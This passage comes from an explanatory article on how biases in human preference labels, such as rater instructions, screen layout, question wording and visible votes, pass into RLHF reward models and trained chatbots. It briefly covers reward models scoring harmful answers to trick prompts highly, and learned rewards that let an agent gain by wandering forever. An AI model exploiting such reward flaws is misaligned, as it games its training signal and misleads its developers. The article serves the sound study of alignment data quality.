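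This is reassuring about errors that the reward model adds to the labels, but not about bias in the labels themselves. The stand-in's scores defined what counted as a good answer in the experiment, so if it had given hedged answers higher scores, a better reward model would have learned that bias more accurately.

### When the trait does not spread

Amplification is small when the base policy almost never or almost always shows the trait. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 for a trait found in 30% of answers but only about 0.01 for one found in 1% or 99%. Shapira and colleagues infer that a base policy that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, should resist becoming sycophantic. But a rare trait can grow a great deal in relative terms. With a lead of 0.20 points and β = 10, hedging would rise from 1% to 7%, and a rise like that could matter if the trait were dangerous. Only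 a trait with a base probability of exactly 0 or 1 is fixed, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out for a choice between two answers. More rounds of training don't change this. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives a formula for repeated exact updates, and in it each round only rescales probabilities that are already positive.

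Differences in quality can outweigh the tilt. If hedged answers are also less clear, and raters mark them down 0.30 points for this, their net lead is −0.10. At β = 10, training then reduces hedging from 30% to about 14%. Without the guideline, hedging would have fallen to about 2%, so the guideline has a large effect even though training has not amplified hedging relative to the base policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's analysis captures this effect because it compares a policy trained on the distorted labels with one trained on labels without the distortion.

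A third exception arises because the bias statistic averages log-odds, so a few lopsided losses can cancel many narrow wins. Suppose nine-tenths of hedged answers are ordinary, and raters choose these over plain answers 60% of the time. The remaining tenth hedge absurdly, and raters choose them only 2% of the time. Hedged answers still win 54% of mixed pairs, almost the same share as in the original example. But the mean reward gap is slightly negative (−0.02), so very weak optimisation makes hedging rarer.

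Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible even when answers with the trait win nearly every comparison. In this example, however, hedging becomes more common than in the base policy once β passes about 0.03, because the absurd answers lose almost all their weight and the moderately hedged ones become dominant. More generally, if all plain answers score alike and hedged answers win more than half of mixed pairs, the reversal must end before β reaches 1.

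Rare answers with very high scores can have the opposite effect. If every hedged answer scores 1, while 99% of plain answers score 0 and 1% score 5, weak optimisation favours hedging because its average score is higher. Above a β of about 1, the high-scoring plain answers dominate and hedging becomes rarer than it was in the base policy. A measured gap in mean scores is therefore not enough to predict whether strong optimisation will increase or reduce hedging.

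### Errors in single items and errors that follow a feature

Errors tied to single items, such as a misread answer or raters following one another on one pair, average out even when each is much larger than the guideline's effect. If these errors shift the log-odds by one point in a random direction on each of 10,000 mixed pairs, their average is typically about 0.01 points from zero, while the guideline's 0.20-point shift remains.

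A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has labelled. It can apply a learned preference for hedging to any of them, and optimisation can then produce more hedged answers. A rater's misreading of one answer about volcanoes gives the reward model no such general pattern to learn. At worst, the reward model memorises the wrong score for that answer, which the policy is unlikely to write again word for word. A bias can spread only if it depends on a feature that the reward model can detect and the policy can produce.

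Experiments with random errors fit this account. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly reversed labels in several preference datasets and found that the resulting reward models were fairly robust. The reversals mainly changed the models' confidence, and on one dataset, reversing 30% of the labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons in which random choice changed 33.6% of the error-free labels. Optimised reward still followed the same kind of growth curve, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that noisy labels need larger samples before the errors average out.

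Random reversals also dilute a shared bias. If 30% of labels flip, a 55% preference for hedging becomes 52%. But they dilute preferences for accuracy and usefulness in the same way, so they do not selectively reduce the bias.

### Labels made under different instructions

So far every mixed pair has had the same tilt, but in practice developers may combine labels from batches with different guidelines, and the reward model usually has no record of which guideline applied. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive. Besides the guideline, this includes a rater's identity, mood or reading of an ambiguous instruction.

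Their main theorem is that a reward model trained in the ordinary way on such labels ranks answers by *Borda count*, if the data is unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

The result can be surprising. Imagine that raters compare a plain answer, a hedged answer and a refusal. In 60% of the labels, the guideline asked for directness, and raters rank the plain answer first, the hedged answer second and the refusal last. In the other 40%, the guideline warned against overconfidence, and they rank the hedged answer first, the refusal second and the plain answer last. The combined labels give these win rates:

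| Answer | Against plain | Against hedged | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain answer beats each of the others, but the hedged answer has the highest average, and so the highest reward, only because it beats the refusal so easily. If the developer removed refusals from the comparisons, the plain answer would come first, even though no rater had changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda count. The effect of a guideline can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data.

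Borda count also does not account for how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain ten, mentioning the grant gives users an average benefit of 1.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

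Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the variation caused by hidden context has the same distribution for every answer, is independent across answers, and meets a mild technical condition. A guideline about hedging that reaches only some raters breaks the first of these conditions, because it makes judgements of hedged answers vary more than judgements of plain ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. How far ordinary RLHF can fall short of the best average benefit remains an open question, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calls pressing.

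A test on real labels shows what pooling can do. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

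| Labels used for training | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both sets was almost as good at judging helpfulness as the one trained on helpfulness alone, but it preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the one trained on harmlessness. Neither group of raters had been asked to make that compromise. The experiment measured reward models' scores but did not train a chatbot on them.

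### What unlimited data and exact optimisation leave out

When labels are limited, the size of a learned bias depends partly on chance. From only 100 mixed pairs, the reward model could easily learn no preference for hedging or one twice as strong as the raters', and strong optimisation would act on whatever preference it had learned.

The reward model may also be wrong about answers unlike those that raters saw. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that is much worse than the best one, mainly because optimisation changes which answers the policy writes. Comparisons between mildly hedged answers and plain ones provide little evidence about answers that contain only caveats. The reward model may score those even higher, or much lower, and we can't tell which from the 0.20-point lead.

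Real training doesn't reach the exact solution either. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, which corresponds to a β of 10,000. At that value, even a 0.20-point lead would make the ideal policy hedge practically all the time. But the number and size of training steps also limit how far a policy moves, and their runs stopped after 6,000 steps. The scale of the scores matters too, since doubling every score has the same effect in the formula as doubling β. The 76% in the example therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular system.

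Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same network for all of them. Training it to hedge on medical questions could make it hedge on arithmetic too, even if raters never favoured hedging there. Training it to answer arithmetic questions plainly could also limit its hedging elsewhere.

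## Experiments that change the instructions, the question or the screen

The calculations so far assume that a new line in the guidelines moves raters from 50% to 55%. Researchers measure how much cues actually change labels by giving people the same items and varying the wording, the order of the questions or the layout of the screen. Most of the experiments below used tweets, film reviews or a simple game. Two used chatbot answers, but neither compared different guidelines.

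### Asking about hate speech first or second

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) had about a thousand people label 20 tweets as hate speech, as merely offensive or as neither. They recruited the raters through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. *Annotation Sensitivity*, a follow-up by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), reports that raters asked about hate speech first marked 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while those asked about offensive language first marked 39.3%.

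Slides from the same project, Eckman, Beck and colleagues' *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), show that the groups also differed in which answers let raters skip the remaining question. Raters asked about hate speech first were done with a tweet if they said yes, while those asked about offensive language first were done if they said no. Raters in a hurry therefore had a reason to report more hate speech in the first group and less in the second.

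The percentages fit this explanation. Raters put 18% of tweets in neither category when hate speech came first and 27% when offensive language came first. Survey researchers know that people sometimes give wrong answers to avoid follow-up questions. *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis (Beck, 2025), reports a similar effect among people checking suggested labels that they believed an AI had produced. They corrected fewer labels when flagging an error also meant supplying the right value. A preference-labelling screen could create the same incentive if it required a written reason only when a rater called an answer harmful.

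The order of the tweets seemed to matter even more. According to the slides, raters marked a middling group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time right after reading milder ones, and 33% of the time right after reading worse ones. These were preliminary results on very few tweets. Comparing answers in pairs would probably weaken such an effect, because a rater who has become stricter is stricter about both answers.

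### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues removed the option to skip. They recruited 917 raters in the United States, assigned each at random to one of five layouts, and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets under every layout. All raters read the same definitions and examples and judged each tweet they saw on both hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Marked as offensive | Marked as hate speech |
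|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters still found more hate speech when asked about it first, but only by 1.4 points with alternating screens and 1.7 points with separate batches, compared with 7.3 points in the earlier study. The two studies used different sets of tweets, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the earlier gap came from the skipping. Tiredness may explain part of the remaining gap, since Beck describes a later analysis in which raters became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

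The widest gap, between 26.8% and 33.5%, is 0.32 in log-odds. That is more than the 0.20 in the invented example about hedging, although labeling a tweet yes or no is different from choosing between two answers. Raters marked the least hate speech when both categories shared one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters could tick both categories, but some may have stopped after one. Seeing the categories side by side may also have led raters to exaggerate the difference. The researchers never reversed the order of the buttons on that screen, and say in hindsight that they should have.

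They then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested all five models on tweets outside the training data. The models' predictions differed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, pairs of models scored between 0.75 and 0.84 for hate speech and between 0.68 and 0.90 for offensive language.

The experiment shows clearly that layout changes labels, but less clearly that the change carries through to a trained model. If each model had learned the effects of its own layout, it should have been best at predicting labels from that layout, and it wasn't. The researchers also collected only one set of labels per layout. Two sets from the same layout would have come from different raters and produced somewhat different models too, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement the layouts caused.

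### Wording and examples in the guidelines

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) compared seven sets of instructions for raters. The raters read either a film review with its verdict (positive or negative) or a common-sense question with its answer, and marked the words that mattered for that verdict or answer. Three raters marked each of the 100 reviews and 100 questions under each set of instructions. The table gives the average share of words they marked.

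| Instruction | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each word that supports the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Mark each word that is critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% |
| Mark the parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
| Mark the parts that are critical for predicting the answer | 38% | 36% |
| Mark the parts that support the answer, with examples that mark few words | 36% | 33% |
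| Mark the parts that support the answer, with examples that mark long phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Mark each word whose removal would make you less confident | 21% | 20% |

Replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" made raters mark fewer words in the reviews and more in the questions, at least when the instruction referred to words. This would have been hard to predict from the meaning of the phrases. Some of the difference may be chance, since each text had only three raters.

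The effect of the examples is easier to interpret. Two groups read the same instruction, and each saw four worked examples. Raters whose examples had long phrases marked then marked more themselves, by nine points on the reviews and five on the questions. But the examples did not make raters agree more with one another. On the reviews, only the precise definition in the last row did that, and most of the findings about agreement did not hold for the questions. Raters can therefore copy the general look of an example and still disagree about a particular text.

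The choice of instruction also changed which method ranked first in a later evaluation. Chiang and Lee used the review labels to score five methods for explaining which words a model relied on. Integrated Gradients came first against labels made under the precise definition, with an agreement of 0.47, but third against labels from raters who had seen the long examples, with 0.34. Developers who test a reward model only on labels made under their own guidelines run a similar risk, because a different model might score best under other guidelines.

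### From a question to a learned reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, followed the effect of a cue much further, though only in a grid world, a simple game played on a board of squares. A van drives towards a destination worth 50 points. Each move loses a point or two, a coin adds one, a roadblock takes one away, and hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the game. Raters learned these rules by playing, then chose between two short paths at a time, each usually three moves long.

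There are two sensible ways to judge such a path. Its *partial return* is the number of points it has collected so far. Its *regret* is the number of points it has thrown away compared with perfect play:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{points so far} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the most a perfect player could still earn from a given square. The formula holds when moves have no random effects. If two paths start from the same square, the one with less regret has the higher possible final score.

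Suppose path A collects a coin but ends eight moves from the destination, while path B collects nothing and ends four moves away. On plain road, A has −2 points so far and B has −3, so A has the better partial return. But A can finish with at most 41 points and B with 44, so B has less regret. A learning algorithm has to assume that raters judge by one of these measures, and if the assumption is wrong, it will interpret their choices incorrectly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to know whether they could get raters to judge the way the algorithm assumes.

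The experiments tested three kinds of change. The first displayed each path's points or regret on the screen, without telling raters to use it. The second taught raters to judge by one of these two measures, then asked which path did better on it. The third and lightest changed only the question. The table shows how often raters' choices matched the intended rule, compared with a control group that received none of these changes.

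| Change | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training in the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
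| A different question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| A different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The figures on the screen had a large effect even though nobody told raters to follow them. The training results are less surprising, because those raters answered questions such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so their labels record a calculation more than a preference. When asked how often they agreed that a higher score so far made a path better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average for the regret rule was 6.3. Many raters had evidently applied a rule they only half believed, and the labels would not reveal this.

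In the experiment that changed only the question, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and made choices that fitted partial return about ten percentage points more often, which was statistically significant. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which the researchers wrote to encourage judgement by regret. This wording had no significant effect on the labels (p = 0.69 in the main test). The control group's choices already fitted regret about 70% of the time, so there was less room for improvement.

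The researchers then learned a reward from each group's labels, much as developers train a reward model. They computed the best strategy for that reward and scored it under the game's real rules. They called a strategy near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from random to perfect play. Labels from both reworded questions led to near-optimal strategies more often than labels from the neutral question when the algorithm assumed the matching rule.

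For the question about immediate outcomes, these results trace the effect of the wording through raters' choices and the learned reward to behaviour. For the other question, the first step is missing, since play improved although the labels had not detectably changed. The researchers judged improvements by comparing curves and ran no statistical test on them, so luck could explain the improvement with the other question.

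Labels that fit the rule better did not always produce better play, either. Raters trained in partial return followed the rule closely, yet the rewards learned from their labels performed worse than those from the control group. The researchers blame a known weakness of that rule. When two paths have the same number of moves, adding the same amount to the reward for every move does not change how they compare, but it can let an agent earn more by wandering forever than by reaching the destination. Most of the pairs had paths of equal length, so they could not rule out such rewards.

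A follow-up with ten raters in each group added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. In this version, regret measures only the quality of the decisions, while another measure, the *change in expected return*, also counts where the van happens to land. Neither of two reworded questions significantly moved raters towards the rule it was written to favour. But "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was written to favour the change in expected return, significantly moved them towards regret instead, a shift that a developer checking only for the intended effect would have missed.

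The experiment on wording is also very small, with nine raters per group after the researchers discarded 33 of the original 60 for failing attention or comprehension checks. The comprehension test came after the labelling, so the wording could have influenced who passed. The significance tests treat each label as a separate observation, although every rater supplied nearly 50. If labels from the same rater correlate at just 0.05, the formula for effective numbers given earlier reduces the 437 labels on immediate outcomes to about 130 independent ones. A ten-point difference between two groups of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

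Unlike in chatbot training, the game's raters knew the exact value of everything, and the researchers could compute perfect play. The experiment had no base policy, so it can't show amplification in the sense used for chatbots. The cue was also meant to help, and in several cases it did. But the experiment does show that a few words in a question can, in principle, affect what a machine ends up doing.

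Telling raters what their labels are for may also be a cue. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024 and 2025) in which people answered differently when they believed their responses would train an AI. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted it to have. That is a bias if the developer wants to know what people themselves would choose, but perhaps not if the developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave.

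### Scoring answers one at a time or in pairs

A developer can also have raters score each answer alone, then infer preferences from the scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared this format with direct choices between answers, using 720 pairs of chatbot answers from the Anthropic dataset mentioned earlier. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, each did both tasks on the same material at different times. They scored single answers from 1 to 5 and chose between the answers in each pair, with ties allowed. The raters judged "quality", a word that Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left undefined in the instructions.

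The same rater gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time and opposite verdicts 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of the two verdicts was a tie. Two different raters who both chose between pairs gave the same verdict 59% of the time and opposite verdicts 19% of the time. Changing the format therefore changed the verdict about as often as changing the rater did, but reversed it less often.

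The formats may measure different things, as Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude, but people also change their minds on a second look when the format stays the same. Nobody in the study repeated a task in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the 40% is due to the format.

The format also affected which items were difficult for raters. The items raters disagreed on most under each format overlapped by only about a quarter. When developers discard disputed items to clean up their data, as some do, the format therefore influences which items remain and what the reward model learns.

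Raters showed no sign of favouring whichever answer came first. They chose the first answer in 43% of pairs and the second in 37%, but the first answers also received higher scores when raters saw them alone, so they were probably just better. This check is useful because a pairwise label alone could reflect either an answer's quality or its place on the screen.

### Swapping a choice after the rater has made it

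All these effects would be easier to understand if raters often had no firm preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology called choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and some explained in detail why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

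Wu recruited 50 raters through Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed the rater one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per rater, the answer shown was the one the rater had rejected. Raters could not go back to see the two answers side by side.

Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One rater had picked an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed an answer saying that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

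The usual summary, that 91% of swaps went unnoticed, goes too far. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reason said outright that the answer was the wrong one. Nine raters who never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. The written reasons also give a mixed picture:

| What the rater wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the answer was not the one they had chosen | 9.0% |
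| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 35.5% |

Raters clearly defended the wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. In another third, they raised no objection but seem to have remembered something about the answer they had chosen. AI models sorted the reasons into these groups, and Wu checked the results by hand. Some of the silent raters may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or wanted to finish and be paid.

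The experiment suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are shallow. A rater with a strong and considered view seems unlikely to describe the merits of the rejected answer a moment later. The raters' choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which also suggests that many of the choices were close. A cue is most likely to change a choice when the rater sees little difference between the answers.

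But the experiment does not show that instructions influence such choices, because all the raters received the same instructions and the trick came after they had chosen. Wu argues that raters who don't object leave corrupted labels in the data. That would be true if something in a real labelling system reversed their choices, but an ordinary system records the choice they made.

Wu did not ask raters to judge the same pairs again, though a second judgement would have been more informative. In earlier research that Wu cites, people who had received the wrong photograph were influenced by the swap when they chose between faces again. If raters did the same with chatbot answers, a false statement about what they prefer would be enough to change their later labels.

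## Experiments that show people what others answered

Raters may also see or hear what other people chose. In the models of herding, this can enlarge a shared bias, depending on whether raters copy in proportion to the votes they see or side with whichever answer is ahead. The experiments below used search results, guessing games, songs and scientific papers, but they show much about how people respond to one another's votes.

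### Invented votes on search results

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers earned three cents for each document they labelled as relevant or not relevant to a search topic. Experts at NIST, the American standards agency, had already labelled the documents, which were web pages, news reports and medical articles. Without any cue, workers matched the experts' labels about 80% of the time.

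In the first experiment on social influence, the screen showed how many of ten earlier workers had supposedly chosen each label. Eickhoff invented these numbers and used the same range, from zero to ten, for 150 relevant and 150 irrelevant documents. The higher the number shown for "relevant", the more likely workers were to choose that label, whether or not experts had judged the document relevant.

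High counts pulled workers up more than low counts pulled them down, and a nearly even split of four to six votes out of ten had little effect. This is a first sign that people respond to a clear majority. If they copied others in proportion to the votes, going from four votes to six would matter as much as going from eight to ten.

### Real votes, and the programs trained on them

Real votes are seldom as lopsided as invented ones, so Eickhoff also showed workers the true counts, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Workers who couldn't see the votes agreed only slightly more often with large majorities than with small ones, as one would expect if some documents are easier than others. Workers who could see them agreed much more often as the number of votes rose.

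Eickhoff blames early mistakes that later workers followed. That can't be the whole explanation, because later workers also followed early correct votes, and at 80% accuracy there are four of those for every mistake. If workers had copied earlier votes in proportion to how common they were, average accuracy would have stayed at 80%. Perhaps workers who saw a count read the document less carefully, or perhaps a narrow majority misjudged some documents and later workers sided with it, which increased the share of wrong votes.

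The loss of accuracy was larger in a second experiment with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, each judged by three workers in every condition. Overall accuracy was 79% with the votes hidden and 69% with the votes shown. The loss ranged across the nine sets of topics from one percentage point on two of the medical sets to 22 points on one set of news topics.

Eickhoff then used the labels to train two programs that sort documents by relevance. One, LambdaMART, combines many decision trees, and the other is a neural network. For comparison, Eickhoff included BM25, a fixed formula that matches words and needs no labels. The table gives each method's score against the experts' labels, where 1 is a perfect order.

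| Documents | Program | Trained with votes shown | Trained with votes hidden | Trained on expert labels | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | LambdaMART | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Web pages | Neural network | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Medical articles | LambdaMART | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Medical articles | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| News reports | LambdaMART | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
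| News reports | Neural network | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Showing workers the votes made every trained program worse, and the difference was statistically significant in all cases but one (LambdaMART on medical articles). When the neural network was trained on labels from workers who had seen votes, it did worse on all three collections than the fixed formula, which needs no labels.

The damage therefore reached the trained programs, which produced poorer rankings. Few experiments on social influence have checked for such an effect. But the result is not evidence of amplification, because Eickhoff did not measure whether the programs came to favour a particular kind of document, and there was no base policy to compare them with.

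The same labels would also have misled anyone who used them to compare finished search systems. Eickhoff ranked systems from past research competitions by how well they did on each set of labels, then compared each ranking with the one based on the experts' labels. For the 1995 news topics, the correlation with the expert ranking was 0.86 with the votes hidden and 0.65 with the votes shown. For one of the medical sets, it was 0.79 either way.

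### First guesses, blank fields and decoys

Three companion tests involved no votes but used the same kind of task. In one, workers first saw only the topic and three nearly useless facts about the document: its age, its length and a random number that Eickhoff called the "k-Index". They guessed whether the document was relevant and were right 49% of the time. They then saw the document itself and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose only to 67%, while workers who saw everything at once reached 81%. We would expect this result if about 44% of workers kept their first guess and the rest judged afresh.

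Workers did no worse when they saw the document before the useless facts, which suggests that the early guess caused the harm. The result also shows that people can cling to an opinion of their own that has no basis.

The second test displayed the same three facts but marked them "unknown" for half of the documents. Workers called 59% of documents relevant when the facts were filled in and 44% when they were missing, although the facts had little to do with relevance and workers could see how long a document was. The gaps apparently made them doubtful. Eickhoff then hid each fact at random, with a chance that varied between groups of workers. Votes for "relevant" fell as that chance rose to about 60%, then partly recovered at higher levels, perhaps because workers got used to the gaps. A preference-labelling screen that showed a source for one answer and "unknown" for the other could have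 a similar effect.

The third test is relevant to developers who have raters rank several answers at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Workers ranked one relevant document and two irrelevant ones. When the second irrelevant document was similar to the first but worse, workers put the first irrelevant document at the top 35% of the time. When the second was unrelated to either of the other documents, they did so 12% of the time. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. If it also applies to chatbot answers, the label for a pair taken from a longer ranking depends partly on the other answers in that ranking.

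Eickhoff also pooled the labels from the four biased conditions (visible votes, first guesses, missing facts and decoys) by majority vote. The pooled labels were right 69% of the time, about the same as the average for the four conditions. If the conditions' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 76% of the time. The conditions seem to have mostly mislabeled the same documents, even though they had different flaws.

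### Telling people which answer is popular

Choosing between two answers is closer to preference labelling than judging one document. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked people questions with exact numerical answers, such as how many dots a picture contained, and had them choose the better of two randomly generated answers. A control group of 586 people chose the first answer 52% of the time. Another 587 people saw the same layout with a false note that the first answer, which the researchers had picked at random, was the most popular. They chose it 59% of the time.

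The note shifted the log-odds by 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the guideline in the invented example about hedging. Few measurements of social influence can be compared directly with a preference label, as this one can. However, the questions had right answers, and people earned 50 cents regardless of how well they chose.

Burghardt and colleagues fitted a simple model to the choices, in which some people pick at random, some take the first answer regardless of its quality, and the rest choose the answer closer to their private guess. The note cut the share who picked at random from 28% to 8%. Among everyone else, it raised the share who took the first answer from 5% to 21%. Together, these estimates imply that choices made without regard to quality fell from 32% to 27% of the total, but that most of them now favoured the same answer. This makes the labels less useful for averaging, which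 reduces random error but not a shared bias.

The note always appeared with the first answer, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have worked on the second. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) found, in an earlier experiment with longer lists, that perceived popularity strengthened people's preference for answers near the top. Popularity and position could therefore reinforce each other on a labelling screen.

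A running count of votes creates a further problem, because each new vote affects the next. Burghardt and colleagues simulated a website that always put the leading answer first and marked it as popular. If *p* is the share of non-random voters who simply take the first answer, and *s* is the share who would choose the better answer on quality alone, the better answer is sure to end up in front only if

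$$s > \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.2, a worse answer with a small early lead could stay in front even after 20,000 votes if fewer than 62.5% of people preferred the better answer on its merits. Many pairs of chatbot answers are probably this closely matched, as Wu's experiment suggested.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had seen something similar in a field experiment on songs. As Burghardt and colleagues recount it, ranking the songs by other people's choices made popularity more unequal and less predictable. The best songs tended to rank high and the worst low, but the others could land almost anywhere, even from identical starting conditions. Judging songs is more like judging chatbot answers than counting dots is. But chance moved the songs up or down, so a similar effect on preference labels would mostly add noise.

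### When the majority is right, and when it is wrong

In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) measured how people respond to majorities of different sizes. In a pilot study, 450 people looked at a photograph of a jar and guessed whether it held more or fewer than 350 sweets. They then saw the answers of ten simulated players and could change their own. Between one and nine of the simulated players agreed with them, depending on the group.

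Only 4% of people changed their answer when most of the simulated players agreed with them, and only 7% did when the players were evenly split. When most disagreed, 30% changed. More than half of people switched when nine of the ten players disagreed, but in every other group fewer than a quarter did. The workers in Eickhoff's first experiment also mostly ignored an even split and followed a lopsided one.

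The main experiment used real votes. Sixty groups of 20 people each answered a factual question with two options, such as whether a dessert had more or fewer than 200 calories. They saw one another's votes and could revise their own twice. One group began evenly split. The others fared as follows:

| First majority | Groups | Became more accurate | Became less accurate | Did not change | Average change |
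|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 | +9.3 points |
| Wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 | −6.3 points |

Social influence helped when the majority started out right and usually did harm when it started out wrong. People whose first answer was wrong changed it more often (21% did, against 13% of those who were right), but not often enough to help most of the groups with a wrong majority. Accuracy rose by about 2.4 points on average across all 59 groups. That average is a poor guide to the effect of influence in general, because the researchers chose the questions so that some groups would start out wrong.

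These results also help decide between the two kinds of model. The majority grew in 44 groups and shrank in four, whereas under proportional copying it would have been about as likely to shrink as to grow. People follow the majority more than in proportion to its size, though less reliably than Carol does in the cascade example.

This matters when raters share a bias, because the majority then tends to favour the same side. Suppose that each rater, judging alone, has a 55% chance of choosing the hedged answer. If the next rater sees five such votes and always sides with the majority, that rater chooses the hedged answer 59% of the time. With 19 votes, as in Becker and colleagues' groups, the figure is 67%. Real raters would not always follow the majority, so the increase would be smaller, but it would still favour the hedged answer on every pair where raters already leaned that way, so herding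 would add bias to the labels as well as noise.

Visible votes can also make a preference look much stronger than it is. In one of Becker and colleagues' groups, 53% of people gave the wrong answer at first and 74% did at the end. If these had been votes on two chatbot answers, the winner's lead under the Bradley-Terry formula would have grown from 0.12 points to 1.05. The researchers singled this group out, so it isn't typical. No majority is wrong on questions of taste, but any growth in the majority would still mislead a developer who wants to know how divided people are.

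When opinions are reduced to two options, a group's votes can become less accurate even as its estimates improve. Becker and colleagues reanalysed older experiments in which people estimated quantities and saw one another's estimates. In one group, the average guess for the calories in a meal rose from 435 to 466, closer to the true figure of 729. Yet the share of people who guessed below 600, and so would have voted wrongly on whether the meal had more than 600 calories, rose from 74% to 84%. Preference raters who discussed how much better one answer was might likewise reach a more moderate view, but the win-or-loss labels made from it could still become more one-sided.

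### A large trial that found no herding

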